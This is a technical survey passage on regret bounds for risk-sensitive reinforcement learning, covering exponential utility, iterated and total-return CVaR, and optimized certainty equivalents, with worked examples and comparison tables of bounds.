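Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first regret bounds for exponential utility with unknown transitions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so the total is at most H, and transitions vary with the step. Their algorithm RSVI ("risk-sensitive value iteration") works backwards through the steps before each episode:

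1. For each state-action pair, average exp(β·(reward + estimated next value)) over all past visits. Call the result w.
2. Compute a bonus b of order |exp(βH) − 1|·√(S/N), where N is the number of visits.
3. If β is positive, estimate the action's value as (1/β)·log(w + b). If β is negative, use (1/β)·log(w − b).
4. Cap the value at the number of steps remaining, and give untried actions that maximum.

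Subtracting a bonus is optimistic when β is negative, because a high return makes exp(βR) small, so a smaller average means a higher value. Suppose β = −2 and 60 of 100 gambles have succeeded. Then the average is w = 0.6·e⁻² + 0.4 ≈ 0.481, for a value of 0.366. Subtracting a bonus of 0.1 raises the value to −½·log(0.381) ≈ 0.482, while adding it would lower the value to −½·log(0.581) ≈ 0.271.

With high probability, RSVI's regret is at most of order

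[(exp(3|β|H²) − 1)/|β|]·S√(AK),

up to logarithms. As β goes to 0, this becomes H²S√(AK), the bound that an L1 confidence set gives for expected reward. Otherwise it can be enormous. With 10 steps and β = −0.1, a mild aversion to risk, the exponential factor is about 10¹³.

### Removing H² from the exponent

The square in the exponent comes from the proof's third step, which compares planned and true values. The logarithm in the recursion can magnify an error in the next value by up to exp(|β|H). If the proof uses this worst-case factor at each of the episode's H steps, the factors multiply to exp(|β|H²).

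Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by taking the exponential of both sides of the recursion:

exp(β·Qₕ(s,a)) = Σ Pₕ(s′|s,a)·exp(β·(rₕ(s,a) + Vₕ₊₁(s′))).

This equation is linear in the exponentiated values. For positive β, an error at the next step is now multiplied only by exp(β × this step's reward). The product of these factors over the episode is exp(β × total reward), which is at most exp(βH). The proof takes the logarithm just once, at the end.

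The bonus also had to change. An error at step h may already carry a factor of exp(β(h − 1)) from earlier rewards, so RSVI's constant bonus would lead to a total of about exp(2βH). The new algorithm, RSVI2, makes the bonus proportional to |exp(β(H − h + 1)) − 1|, which shrinks as the episode goes on. This is still large enough, because fewer remaining steps leave less room for error. The regret falls to order

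[(exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β|]·HS√(AK).

With 10 steps and β = −0.1, this is only 1.7 times the bound for expected reward.

The general bound for trajectory scores gives the same result. For positive β, exp(βR) is a score between 1 and exp(βH), so its range G is exp(βH) − 1. With transitions that vary by step, the regret in this score is of order G·HS√(AK). The logarithm has slope at most 1 for scores above 1, so dividing this bound by β gives a bound on the regret in utility. The steps of the standard regret argument therefore still hold for exponential utility if planned and true values are compared before taking the logarithm.

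### Why rare events make learning expensive

Some exponential factor is unavoidable, even though exponential utility, like expected reward, always lies between 0 and H.

Suppose β = −1 and an action earns the full reward of 10 in a 10-step episode unless it fails, in which case it earns nothing. If it never fails, its utility is 10. A failure probability of 1 in 1,000 lowers the mean only to 9.99 but lowers the utility to about 6.9, because exp(−R) is 1 after a failure and about 0.000045 otherwise, so failures account for 96% of the average of exp(−R). An action that fails twice as often has a utility of about 6.2. The agent loses about 0.7 in utility each time it picks the worse action, but it needs thousands of episodes to learn which action is worse.

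The same reasoning gives the rate. Let the failure probability p be about exp(−|β|H), so that failures and successes contribute equally to the average. After K tries, with K well above 1/p, the agent can't reliably distinguish p from p + √(p/K). Choosing the worse action loses about √(p/K)/(2p|β|) in utility, and over K episodes this adds up to order

√(K/p)/|β| = exp(|β|H/2)·√K/|β|.

The agent can lose at most H in any episode, so the exponential factor means it needs exponentially many episodes before its average loss becomes small. When β is positive, a rare large reward has the same effect.

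The 2020 paper states a lower bound with this exponent, but Liang and Luo (2022), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, report errors in its proof. One problem is that the proof takes a bandit result for fixed arms and large K and applies it to arms whose gap shrinks as K grows. Liang and Luo prove a lower bound of order

[(exp(βH/6) − 1)/β]·√(HSAK)

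for positive β. As β goes to 0, it becomes √(H³SAK), the known lower bound for expected reward. In 2022 this left a gap of √(HS) and a difference between H and H/6 in the exponent. If βH = 6, the exponential parts alone differ by a factor of about 234. The theorem doesn't cover negative β, the case that matters for safety, although the calculation above suggests that the cost is exponential there too.

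How much this matters depends on |β|H. Liang and Luo recommend |β| of order 1/H. The variance of the return can be of order H², so a β of this size allows the variance to weigh about as much as the mean. The regret bound is then polynomial in H. Easier problems may also allow much lower regret. Fei and Xu published the first gap-dependent bounds for exponential utility in 2022.

Liang and Luo's algorithms match RSVI2's bound by estimating the distribution of the return and making it optimistic, which they do by moving a small amount of probability from the lowest returns to the highest possible one. An exact version may have to store on the order of S^H different returns, but the agent can replace each distribution with one on two returns that has the same exponential utility. Planning is then about as fast as in RSVI2.

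### Applying CVaR at every step

The CVaR of the total return needs an augmented state. An iterated risk measure avoids this by changing the objective. With iterated CVaR at level τ, the value of an action is

Qₕ(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + CVaR_τ of Vₕ₊₁(s′),

where s′ is the random next state. Written out, the objective is a nest: the first reward plus the CVaR of (the second reward plus the CVaR of (the third reward plus …)).

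The recursion holds by definition. One number again summarises everything after s′, raising that number never makes an action worse, and earlier rewards add the same constant to every option. A deterministic policy that depends only on the state and step is therefore optimal. This is consistent with Marthe and colleagues' theorem, because iterated CVaR is not a function of the distribution of the total return. Suppose an agent receives 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise. If a single transition decides the outcome, the CVaR at 50% is 0.5. If two fair coin tosses decide it, with 0 for two tails, the value after a first tail is 0, and so is the iterated CVaR at the start. Applying exponential utility step by step, by contrast, gives the same value as applying it to the total return.

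### Optimism for iterated CVaR

*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) proved the first regret bounds for this objective, assuming the same transitions at every step and rewards between 0 and 1. Its algorithm runs the recursion with the observed frequencies and adds a bonus of order (H/τ)/√N. The bonus includes the factor 1/τ because CVaR averages over only the worst fraction τ of cases, which magnifies errors in their probabilities. In the two-route example with τ = 0.5, the gamble's CVaR is 0.2 if it succeeds 60% of the time and 0.48 if it succeeds 74% of the time, so an error of 0.14 in the probability becomes an error of 0.28 in the value.

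The first two steps of the standard regret argument carry over, but the comparison of planned and true values needs a new inequality. CVaR is the lowest average obtainable by reweighting the outcomes without multiplying any probability by more than 1/τ. The weights that give the CVaR of the true next values therefore give an average of the planned next values that is at least the planned CVaR. It follows that the planned CVaR exceeds the true CVaR by at most the average difference between planned and true next values under these weights.

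The proof can repeat this step by step, as it does for expected reward, but the errors now add up along a distorted path on which the agent always meets the worst fraction τ of next states. The agent collects data along the true path. A state can be up to 1/τ^(H−1) times as likely on the distorted path as on the true one, so the last step of the argument, adding up the widths, picks up the square root of this ratio. The regret is at most of order

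S√(H³AK)/τ^((H+1)/2),

up to logarithms. If every state that a policy can reach at some step has probability at least q of being reached then, 1/√q can replace the factor 1/τ^((H−1)/2). For τ = 1, the objective is expected reward and the bound is the familiar S√(H³AK). With τ = 0.05 and only five steps, it is 8,000 times larger.

Du and colleagues prove with an example that such factors are unavoidable in general. The agent starts in a corridor, where each state leads to the next with a small probability μ > τ and otherwise to a better state. The choice of action matters only in the last state of the corridor. With μ = 0.1 and four moves along the corridor, the agent gets there in one in 10,000 episodes. But the iterated CVaR depends entirely on what happens there, because moving further down the corridor is always the worst outcome and has probability greater than τ. As with exponential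 utility, the agent must learn about rare events that dominate the objective.

### The worst path

As τ goes to 0, CVaR becomes a minimum, so the value of an action is its reward plus the lowest value among the possible next states. The agent then maximises the lowest total reward that could occur. This total depends on which transitions are possible, but not on their probabilities.

Du and colleagues' algorithm for this case, MaxWP, needs no bonus because its estimates are already optimistic. It takes the minimum over the next states observed so far, and an unseen next state can only lower that minimum. In the two-route example, the agent values the gamble at 1 until the gamble first fails, which takes 2.5 tries on average. From then on it takes the sure route. Abandoning the gamble after one failure is correct here, although it was a permanent mistake for expected reward.

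The regret bound doesn't grow with K, but it increases as the rarest transitions become rarer. If the gamble failed once in 1,000 tries, the agent would need about 1,000 gambles to see it fail. The agent also can't determine when it has finished learning, because a transition it hasn't seen may be impossible or just very rare. For this reason, Du and colleagues left open how to identify the best policy with a guaranteed level of confidence.

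### Other measures applied step by step

Liang and Luo (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures*, extended these results to any measure that doesn't change too abruptly with the distribution of next values. At each step h, one constant, Dₕ, limits the effect of errors in the probabilities of the next states, and another, Lₕ, limits the effect of errors in their values. For expected reward, Dₕ = H − h and Lₕ = 1. For CVaR, both are 1/τ times as large.

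One of their algorithms adds a bonus of order Dₕ/√N. The other searches over models and can still use the inner step of extended value iteration, shifting probability from the worst next states to the best. This works because none of these measures ever falls when a better next state becomes more likely at the expense of a worse one. Both algorithms have regret of order

Σₕ Dₕ·(L₁·L₂·…·Lₕ₋₁)·S√(AK),

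when transitions vary with the step. In a test with iterated CVaR at 5%, five steps and 10,000 episodes, the search over models had lower regret than the bonus. Algorithms for expected reward and exponential utility had linear regret, which is unsurprising because they were optimising something else.

This generality makes the bound looser. For iterated CVaR it grows like 1/τ^(H−1), whereas Du and colleagues' bound grows like 1/τ^((H+1)/2). With 10 steps and τ = 0.05, these factors are about 5·10¹¹ and 1.4·10⁷. For exponential utility, the general bound again has an exponent of order |β|H², which the 2021 proof had removed. The lower bound is √(H³SAK) times a constant that depends on the risk measure, so the upper bound has the right powers of A and K but still has an extra factor of √S and the product of the Lₕ. Liang and Luo also prove the first bound for iterated measures that grows only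 like log K, divided by the smallest gap in value between a best and an inferior action.

The table gives the main bounds for a total reward of at most H, omitting constants and logarithms. For negative β, the upper bounds hold with |β| in place of β.

| Objective | Method | Transitions | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility | RSVI | vary with the step | [(exp(3βH²) − 1)/β]·S√(AK) |
| Exponential utility | RSVI2 | vary with the step | [(exp(βH) − 1)/β]·HS√(AK) |
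| Exponential utility, β > 0 | lower bound | vary with the step | [(exp(βH/6) − 1)/β]·√(HSAK) |
| Iterated CVaR | Du and colleagues | same at every step | S√(H³AK)/τ^((H+1)/2) |
| Worst path | MaxWP | same at every step | independent of K |

### Consistency over time and its price

The main argument for iterated measures is that the agent never has a reason to abandon its plan. In the earlier example with a random bonus, maximising the CVaR of the total return at 25% meant gambling if the agent missed the bonus. But an agent that applied CVaR again at that point would compare 0 for the gamble with 0.5 for the sure route, and switch to the sure route. With iterated CVaR, the agent plans from the beginning to take the sure route whether or not it gets the bonus, and follows that plan. The CVaR of its total return is then 0.70, although 0.78 is achievable.

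Du and colleagues recommend iterated CVaR where a catastrophe is unacceptable at any stage, such as flying an unmanned helicopter near people, and ordinary CVaR where bad outcomes are only expensive, as in finance. They illustrate the difference with two medical treatments, using the worst 5% of cases. Death has a cost of 1, partial recovery 0.4 or 0.5, and full recovery 0. The first treatment kills one patient in 400 and fully cures 90%. The second kills one in 10,000 and fully cures 98%. Their iterated CVaRs are 1 and 0.2, and their ordinary CVaRs are 0.43 and 0.2, so both criteria favour the second treatment. The paper mistakenly gives the second treatment an ordinary CVaR of 0.501, which would favour the first. It counts partial recoveries as filling the rest of the worst 5%, although they occur in only 2% of cases.

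The example is more useful as a warning about how cautious nesting can be. Iterated CVaR gives the first treatment the same cost as certain death, because at each of two stages the worst 5% of cases consists entirely of the path to death. The resulting number is also hard to interpret, because it is not the CVaR of some smaller fraction of cases. For the second treatment, the CVaR at 0.05³ is 0.9, while the iterated value is 0.2.

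Consistency over time doesn't justify this degree of caution. As in the coin-toss example, the value can fall when the same uncertainty is resolved in two steps instead of one. A designer who makes a robot decide twice as often may therefore make it more cautious, and would have to choose a new τ to keep its behaviour the same.

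## Risk of the total return: CVaR and optimized certainty equivalents (2022–2026)

When an agent applies CVaR at level τ only once, to the total reward of an episode, the result doesn't depend on whether the same randomness occurs in one step or is split across two. But the agent has to remember its reward so far. Tracking this extra number slows planning but doesn't make the environment harder to learn.

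Unless stated otherwise, the total reward in this section is at most 1 and the transitions are the same at every step.

### CVaR as a target and a shortfall

In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev wrote the CVaR of a return R as

CVaR(R) = max over b of { b − E[(b − R)⁺]/τ },

where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. One can think of b as a target and of (b − R)⁺ as the shortfall. Raising the target a little raises the first term by that amount, and raises the shortfall by the same amount in every episode that misses the target. The expression therefore grows until a fraction τ of episodes fall short, and then it declines. The best target is the τ-quantile of the return.

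In the two-route example with τ = 0.5, the gamble has an expected shortfall of 0.4b for any target b up to 1. The expression is b − 0.8b = 0.2b, which is largest at b = 1, so the CVaR is 0.2. Averaging the worst half of cases gives the same answer, since that half contains all the failures (probability 0.4) and some of the successes (probability 0.1), and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The sure route has no shortfall for targets up to 0.5, and beyond that each extra unit of target adds two units of penalty, so its CVaR is 0.5.

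The expected shortfall below a fixed target is an ordinary expected value, so an agent can maximize CVaR by finding the policy with the smallest expected shortfall for each target and then choosing the best target.

### Why the agent must remember its reward

*A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-step example much like the earlier one with a random bonus. The first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The agent then chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that gives 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The objective is the CVaR at 25%.

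If the agent always plays safe, its total is 0.5 or 1.5, and the worst quarter of cases averages 0.5. If it always takes the risk, the worst quarter is split equally between totals of 0 and 1, which also average 0.5. Choosing between these two policies at random doesn't help, because CVaR is a maximum over targets of functions that are linear in the distribution of the return. It is therefore convex in that distribution, so a mixture of two policies is never better than the better one. But if the agent takes the risk only after a first reward of 0, its total is 0 with probability 1/8 and 1.5 otherwise, and the CVaR rises to 0.75.

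Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that the agent needs to remember only its remaining budget, which is the target minus the reward so far. Let Wₕ(s,b) be the smallest expected shortfall achievable from state s at step h with budget b. After the last step, W is b if the budget is still positive and 0 otherwise. At earlier steps,

Wₕ(s,b) = min over a of Σ P(s′|s,a)·Wₕ₊₁(s′, b − r(s,a)), with the sum over next states.

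If the reward is random, the agent averages over it too. The recursion works because b already includes everything past rewards contribute to the final shortfall.

In the two-step example, the best initial budget is 1.5. After a first reward of 0, the budget is still 1.5, and the expected shortfall is 1 for the safe action and 0.375 for the risky one. After a first reward of 1, the budget is 0.5, and the expected shortfall is 0 for the safe action and 0.125 for the risky one. The agent therefore takes the risky action only after a first reward of 0. The overall expected shortfall is 0.1875, so the CVaR is 1.5 − 0.1875/0.25 = 0.75.

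An agent that keeps its original budget has no reason to abandon this plan, because from the second step on it is minimising an ordinary expectation. But once the agent has earned more than its target, its shortfall is 0 whatever it does, so it is indifferent between all remaining actions. A designer would probably want to break these ties in favour of expected reward.

### Why the budget adds nothing to learn

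Adding a budget with 100 levels to a problem with 10 states gives 1,000 augmented states, and an agent that learned about each one separately would need far more data. But the agent already knows how the budget changes, since it just subtracts each reward from the budget. The next state depends on s and a, not on b, so one visit to a state-action pair improves the estimates for every budget. With two actions, the agent has 20 next-state distributions to estimate, the same number as without a budget.

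The standard regret argument therefore applies almost unchanged to a search over models. For each state, budget and action, the planner picks the plausible distribution with the smallest expected shortfall, using the same sorting step as UCRL2. The ranking of next states can differ between budgets, so the chosen model may depend on the history, but the proof for general trajectory scores still holds in that case. The planned CVaR is at least the optimal CVaR. The shortfall is a trajectory score between 0 and 1, so its planned and true values differ by at most the summed confidence widths, and CVaR divides this difference by τ. The regret is of order S√(HAK)/τ, up to logarithms.

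### An imaginary best state

The first published regret bound for this objective used a cruder kind of optimism. Keramati and colleagues had already explored optimistically for CVaR in 2020, but without a regret bound. Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved one for a whole class of objectives, which average the quantiles of the return with chosen weights:

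Φ = ∫ (u-quantile of R) dG(u), for u from 0 to 1.

The function G rises from 0 to 1, and its slope at u is the weight on the u-quantile. A constant slope of 1 gives the expected return. A slope of 1/τ up to τ and 0 afterwards gives CVaR. Other choices of G describe how people tend to misjudge probabilities when they gamble. The regret bound requires the slope to have a finite maximum, so it doesn't apply when the objective is a single quantile, such as the median.

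For every objective in this class, the agent needs to remember only the current state and the reward so far, which together form the augmented state. This is enough because the final augmented state includes the return, and a policy that depends only on the augmented state can reproduce any distribution of final augmented states that a history-dependent policy can. Bastani and colleagues assume that the agent can compute the best such policy in a known model. Methods for doing this exist for CVaR.

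The optimism comes from an imaginary absorbing state with the maximum reward at every step. The planner lowers the estimated probability of every real next state by a margin of order 1/√N(s,a), stopping at zero, and moves the removed probability to the imaginary state. Suppose 60 of 100 gambles have succeeded and the margin is 0.136, the 95% value from Hoeffding's inequality. The planner then assigns probability 0.464 to G, 0.264 to B and 0.272 to the imaginary state.

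With high probability, every policy is at least as likely to exceed any given return in this model as in the true MDP. The model is therefore optimistic for every objective in the class at once, and the agent doesn't have to search for the most favourable model.

The drawback is that the margins add up. If an action has led to ten states equally often in 100 tries, each estimated probability is 0.1. This is less than the margin, so the planner assumes that the action always leads to the imaginary state. With an L1 confidence set at the same 95% level, the planner could move only 0.22 of the probability to the best state.

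The third step of the regret argument compares planned and true value, and here Bastani and colleagues needed a new formula. Let F(x) be the probability that the return is at most x. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, so that the total is at most H, they prove that

Φ = H − ∫ G(F(x)) dx, for x from 0 to H.

For the gamble with τ = 0.5 and a maximum return of 1, F(x) is 0.4 for every x below 1. G(0.4) is 0.8, so Φ = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, as before. When the return distribution has no jumps or flat stretches, the formula follows from integration by parts. Most of the proof deals with the other cases, which include every environment with finitely many possible returns.

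By this formula, if the distribution function F is wrong by at most ε everywhere and the slope of G is at most 1/τ, then the objective Φ is wrong by at most Hε/τ. The indicator that the return is at most x is a trajectory score of 0 or 1, so the summed confidence widths bound the error in F(x) for every x, and therefore bound ε.

The resulting regret is of order S^1.5·√(H³AK)/τ, or S^1.5·√(HAK)/τ when the total reward is at most 1. This is the bound in the paper's theorem; the introduction gives a different one, with H² and A in place of H^1.5 and √A. The theorem's bound is √S times the bound for a search over models, because of how the margins add up.

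Bastani and colleagues tested the algorithm on a frozen lake with four paths, where paths with higher rewards carried a higher risk of falling into a hole. With τ = 0.33, the agent stopped accumulating regret within 40 episodes. UCBVI never stopped, but it was maximising expected reward. An agent that pursued the same CVaR objective but treated its estimates as exact is a more informative comparison. It never settled on the best path either, so optimism made a difference.

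### CVaR-UCBVI

Bastani and colleagues conjectured that exploration bonuses would improve their bound by a factor of S√H. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, confirmed this with an algorithm they call CVaR-UCBVI. They assume that the agent knows the reward distributions. Before each episode, the agent

1. estimates the transition probabilities from its visit counts;
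2. runs the recursion for W backwards with these estimates, subtracting a bonus of √(L/N(s,a)) from the expected shortfall of every action, where L is a logarithm, and replacing negative results by 0;
3. chooses the initial budget b̂ that maximises b − Ŵ(b)/τ, where Ŵ(b) is the computed shortfall from the start state;
4. plays the episode, subtracting each reward from the budget.

The bonus makes Ŵ a lower bound on the true minimum W. Wang and colleagues call this pessimism because the estimate is low, but a lower shortfall is better for the agent. Step 3 subtracts the shortfall, so the lower bound on W gives an upper bound on CVaR.

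As in UCBVI, the bonus has no factor of √S. It also doesn't depend on the budget. The estimate must be accurate for all budgets at once. Since W never changes by more than the budget does, checking a fine grid of budgets is enough, which adds only a logarithm.

The regret of an episode follows from two inequalities. The planned CVaR, b̂ − Ŵ(b̂)/τ, is at least the optimum. The true CVaR of the policy is at least b̂ minus its true expected shortfall divided by τ, because b̂ is one of the targets in the maximum. Subtracting the second from the first gives

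regret of one episode ≤ (true − planned shortfall)/τ.

The bracketed difference is an ordinary regret for expected shortfall, which the UCBVI proof already bounds. With the simple bonus, the total is of order √(HSAK)/τ. A Bernstein bonus, which uses the variance of the estimated shortfall, removes the factor √H and leaves √(SAK)/τ plus lower-order terms.

### How hard CVaR is to learn

Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows only like 1/√τ as τ shrinks, which is slower than the factor 1/τ. The 1/τ factor seems natural because only a fraction τ of episodes affects the objective.

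Suppose τ = 0.05 and two slot machines each pay either 1 or nothing. One fails on 5% of plays, so its worst 5% are all failures and its CVaR is 0. The other fails on 4.5% of plays and has a CVaR of 0.1. Telling the two failure rates apart takes about 0.05/0.005² = 2,000 plays. In general, a difference of ε in the failure rate changes CVaR by ε/τ and takes about τ/ε² plays to detect. For a given ε, a smaller τ increases the loss from choosing the worse machine, but it also makes the difference easier to detect because rarer failures have lower variance. With A machines and K episodes, the hardest case has ε of about √(τA/K), and the regret is about K·ε/τ = √(AK/τ).

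Wang and colleagues extend this to decision processes using a tree in which only the last layer gives rewards. Each path through the tree acts as a separate slot machine, so the lower bound becomes √(SAK/τ).

That left a gap of a factor of 1/√τ, about 4.5 for τ = 0.05. The Bernstein proof bounds regret by roughly (1/τ)·√(SA × summed variances), where each episode contributes the variance of its final shortfall. The proof bounds each variance by 1 because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1. But if b̂ were the true τ-quantile of the return, at most a fraction τ of episodes would fall short, so each variance would be at most τ and the regret would be of order √(SAK/τ).

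However, the agent chooses b̂ from estimates, and quantiles can be impossible to estimate. If a fair coin pays 0 or 1, the median payoff is 0 by the usual convention, but the sample median of an odd number of tosses is 1 half the time, no matter how many tosses there are. Wang and colleagues therefore assumed that the return of every policy has a continuous distribution whose density is at least some p_min > 0. The CVaR formula then has a sharply curved peak, so a nearly optimal target must be close to the quantile.

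This assumption is very restrictive. It fails whenever each state-action pair gives a fixed reward, because only finitely many returns are then possible. It also fails in the hard cases used to prove the lower bound, where returns are 0 or 1. Whether it could be dropped remained open for three years.

### A proof without the density assumption

Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, showed in August 2026 that the same algorithm achieves the better rate without the assumption. The new argument is short:

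1. With a target of 0 the agent can't fall short, so the planned CVaR for that target is 0. The agent chose b̂ because its planned CVaR was at least as high, so b̂ − Ŵ(b̂)/τ ≥ 0. The planned shortfall is therefore at most τ·b̂, which is at most τ.
2. The true expected shortfall is larger than the planned one by some estimation error e, so it is at most τ + e.
3. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the shortfall itself. Its variance is therefore at most its mean, which is at most τ + e.

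The earlier proof was meant to control how often the agent misses its target. Chen instead controls the shortfall, which is how far the return falls below the target on average. If many returns equal the target exactly, a tiny change in the target greatly changes how often the agent misses it but hardly affects the average shortfall. For example, suppose an action returns 0 with probability τ and 1 otherwise. Every target from 0 to 1 then gives the same CVaR, so the agent could not single one out with any amount of data. Even with a target of 1, the variance of the shortfall is only τ(1 − τ).

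The errors e add up to about √(HSAK) over K episodes, apart from a term that hardly grows with K, so the summed variances are at most about τK + √(HSAK). Putting this into the Bernstein bound gives regret of order

√(SAK/τ) + (SAH·K^(1/4) + S²AH)/τ,

up to logarithms. The first term matches the lower bound. The others still contain 1/τ, and they matter for a long time. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and τ = 0.05, the first term becomes the largest only after about 1.6 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With the constants in the theorem and δ = 0.05, it takes about 3·10²⁰. So the result settles how regret grows in the long run, but says little about what to expect from a realistic number of episodes.

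The table compares the leading terms for a total reward of at most 1. The last column gives their size after a million episodes in the same example, without constants or logarithms. Regret can be at most one million.

| Result | Condition on returns | Leading term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | none | S^1.5·√(HAK)/τ | 2,800,000 |
| CVaR-UCBVI, simple bonus | none | √(HSAK)/τ | 280,000 |
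| CVaR-UCBVI, Bernstein bonus (2023) | none | √(SAK)/τ | 89,000 |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Bernstein bonus (2023) | density at least p_min | √(SAK/τ) | 20,000 |
| Chen, same algorithm | none | √(SAK/τ) | 20,000 |
| Lower bound | none | √(SAK/τ) | 20,000 |

The budget does make planning slower. It can take any value between 0 and 1, so in practice the agent rounds rewards up to multiples of some η and plans on a grid. Each of the H rewards can be off by η, so the CVaR can fall by up to Hη. Bastani and colleagues' theorem gives a loss of only η, but their proof gives Hη. Wang and colleagues suggest η = 1/√K. The total loss over K episodes may then reach H√K, which can exceed the leading term when episodes are long. Wang and colleagues bound the running time by S²AH/η² operations per episode, or two billion in the example above. A finer grid would reduce the loss but take longer.

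### Optimized certainty equivalents

The proof for CVaR-UCBVI hardly uses the particular form of the shortfall. In 2025, Wang and colleagues replaced it with a general utility function u and considered objectives of the form

OCE(R) = max over b of { b + E[u(R − b)] }.

Ben-Tal and Teboulle introduced these measures under the name optimized certainty equivalents. One can read the formula as a choice about uncertain income. A person spends b now, and u measures how much they value whatever is left over, or how much a debt would hurt. The function u is concave, with u(0) = 0 and slope 1 at 0 (or, if it has a kink there, slopes on either side of 1). Different choices of u give familiar objectives:

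- u(t) = t/τ for negative t and 0 otherwise gives CVaR.
- u(t) = t − c·t² gives the mean minus c times the variance.
- u(t) = (1 − exp(−βt))/β, with β > 0, gives the risk-averse exponential utility.

The agent again keeps a budget and receives a single reward at the end, u(last reward − remaining budget). In this augmented process the objective is an ordinary expected reward, so the agent can use an existing algorithm for expected reward as a component, or oracle. The oracle has to meet two conditions:

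1. Before each episode, it gives an estimate of the best achievable value for every initial budget, and none of these estimates is too low by more than a small slack.
2. Over K episodes, its estimates for the budgets actually chosen exceed the true values of its policies by a total of at most M·Reg(K), where M is the largest size of u on the interval from −1 to 1 and Reg(K) grows more slowly than K.

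The agent picks the initial budget b that maximizes b plus the estimate, and the oracle supplies the policy. The theorem bounds the regret for the risk objective by M·Reg(K) plus the sum of the slacks. Its proof consists of the two inequalities from CVaR-UCBVI, with u in place of the shortfall.

With UCBVI as the oracle, the regret is of order M·√(HSAK), where M measures how much the utility magnifies errors. M is 1/τ for CVaR and (exp(β) − 1)/β for the exponential utility, so regret for the exponential utility grows exponentially in β here too. For CVaR, the general theorem does not give the finer dependence on τ, but Chen recovers it without a density assumption if the oracle's regret depends on the variance of the shortfall.

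The reduction's main benefit is that it extends to environments with too many states to count. Suppose a robot sees camera images in which only a few features respond to its actions, and the rest is background such as passing traffic. Wang and colleagues use an oracle called GOLF, which learns values directly without a transition model, and prove a regret bound that depends on the number of controllable states but not on the background. Here the budget does increase the bound, which contains the square root of the number of possible total rewards, because an algorithm without a transition model can't use knowledge of how the budget changes.

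They also describe a version that improves its policy with gradient steps instead of optimism. Gradient methods don't explore unfamiliar states on their own, so this version trains on initial budgets drawn at random from a finite set.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on the two-step example. The table gives the optimistic version's average results over ten runs, next to the results of the best policy that ignores the first reward.

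| Objective | Best memoryless policy | Optimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| CVaR at 50% | 1.0 | 1.12 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| Mean minus twice the variance | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Exponential utility, β = 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Exponential utility, β = 2 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

No memoryless policy is optimal for the first four objectives. The best plan for each is to take the risk only after a first reward of 0. For exponential utility, memory doesn't help, as the theory predicts. Neural networks trained by gradient steps to maximise the CVaR at 25% tended to settle on a memoryless policy after about 2,000 steps and found the better one only after about 8,000. In a larger problem, one could easily stop training too early and miss the better policy.

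The reduction is not useful if M is infinite. This happens when u is minus infinity for every negative number, which makes the objective the worst possible return. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, prove that the objective itself causes this problem, so a different method would not solve it. As with the worst path, no fixed number of trials can rule out a very rare failure. They study measures applied at every step and let the agent query a simulator freely. Apart from utilities that reduce to the expectation, they find that learning to a guaranteed accuracy is possible exactly when u is finite everywhere. They note that the impossibility also holds for the total return.

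### Risk about the model instead of chance

All of these objectives concern chance in the environment, whether or not the agent knows that environment. In the two-route example, even an agent with perfect knowledge gives the gamble a CVaR of 0 at 25%. A different kind of caution applies only to what the agent doesn't know.

In Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent has a posterior distribution over models and solves

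V(s) = max over a of CVaR over θ of { r_θ(s,a) + γ·Σ P_θ(s′|s,a)·V(s′) },

where θ is a model drawn from the posterior and γ is a discount factor. The CVaR covers only the uncertainty about θ. Within each model, the agent takes a plain average over next states. It applies CVaR afresh at every step, as though the environment drew a new model each time.

Suppose an agent with a uniform prior has seen 6 successes in 10 gambles. The average success probability over the worst quarter of its posterior is about 0.41, so it prefers the sure route. After 60 successes in 100 gambles, this average is about 0.54, so the agent gambles. Wang and Zhou prove that, for a fixed policy, this caution shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, as long as the data keep covering the actions the policy uses.

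But such an agent is pessimistic. After 10 gambles, it would switch to the sure route and never collect the other 90 observations. Wang and Zhou address this by estimating the CVaR from a limited number of posterior draws, so that chance sometimes makes the uncertain action look better. They prove that the ordinary regret, measured by expected reward, then grows more slowly than the number of interactions.

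*Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) also combines CVaR with a prior over models, but applies it to the learner's total regret. The agent still maximises expected reward. The CVaR is the average regret in the worst fraction τ of outcomes. An outcome includes the model drawn from the prior, the transitions and any random choices by the learner, so the CVaR reflects both uncertainty about the model and chance.

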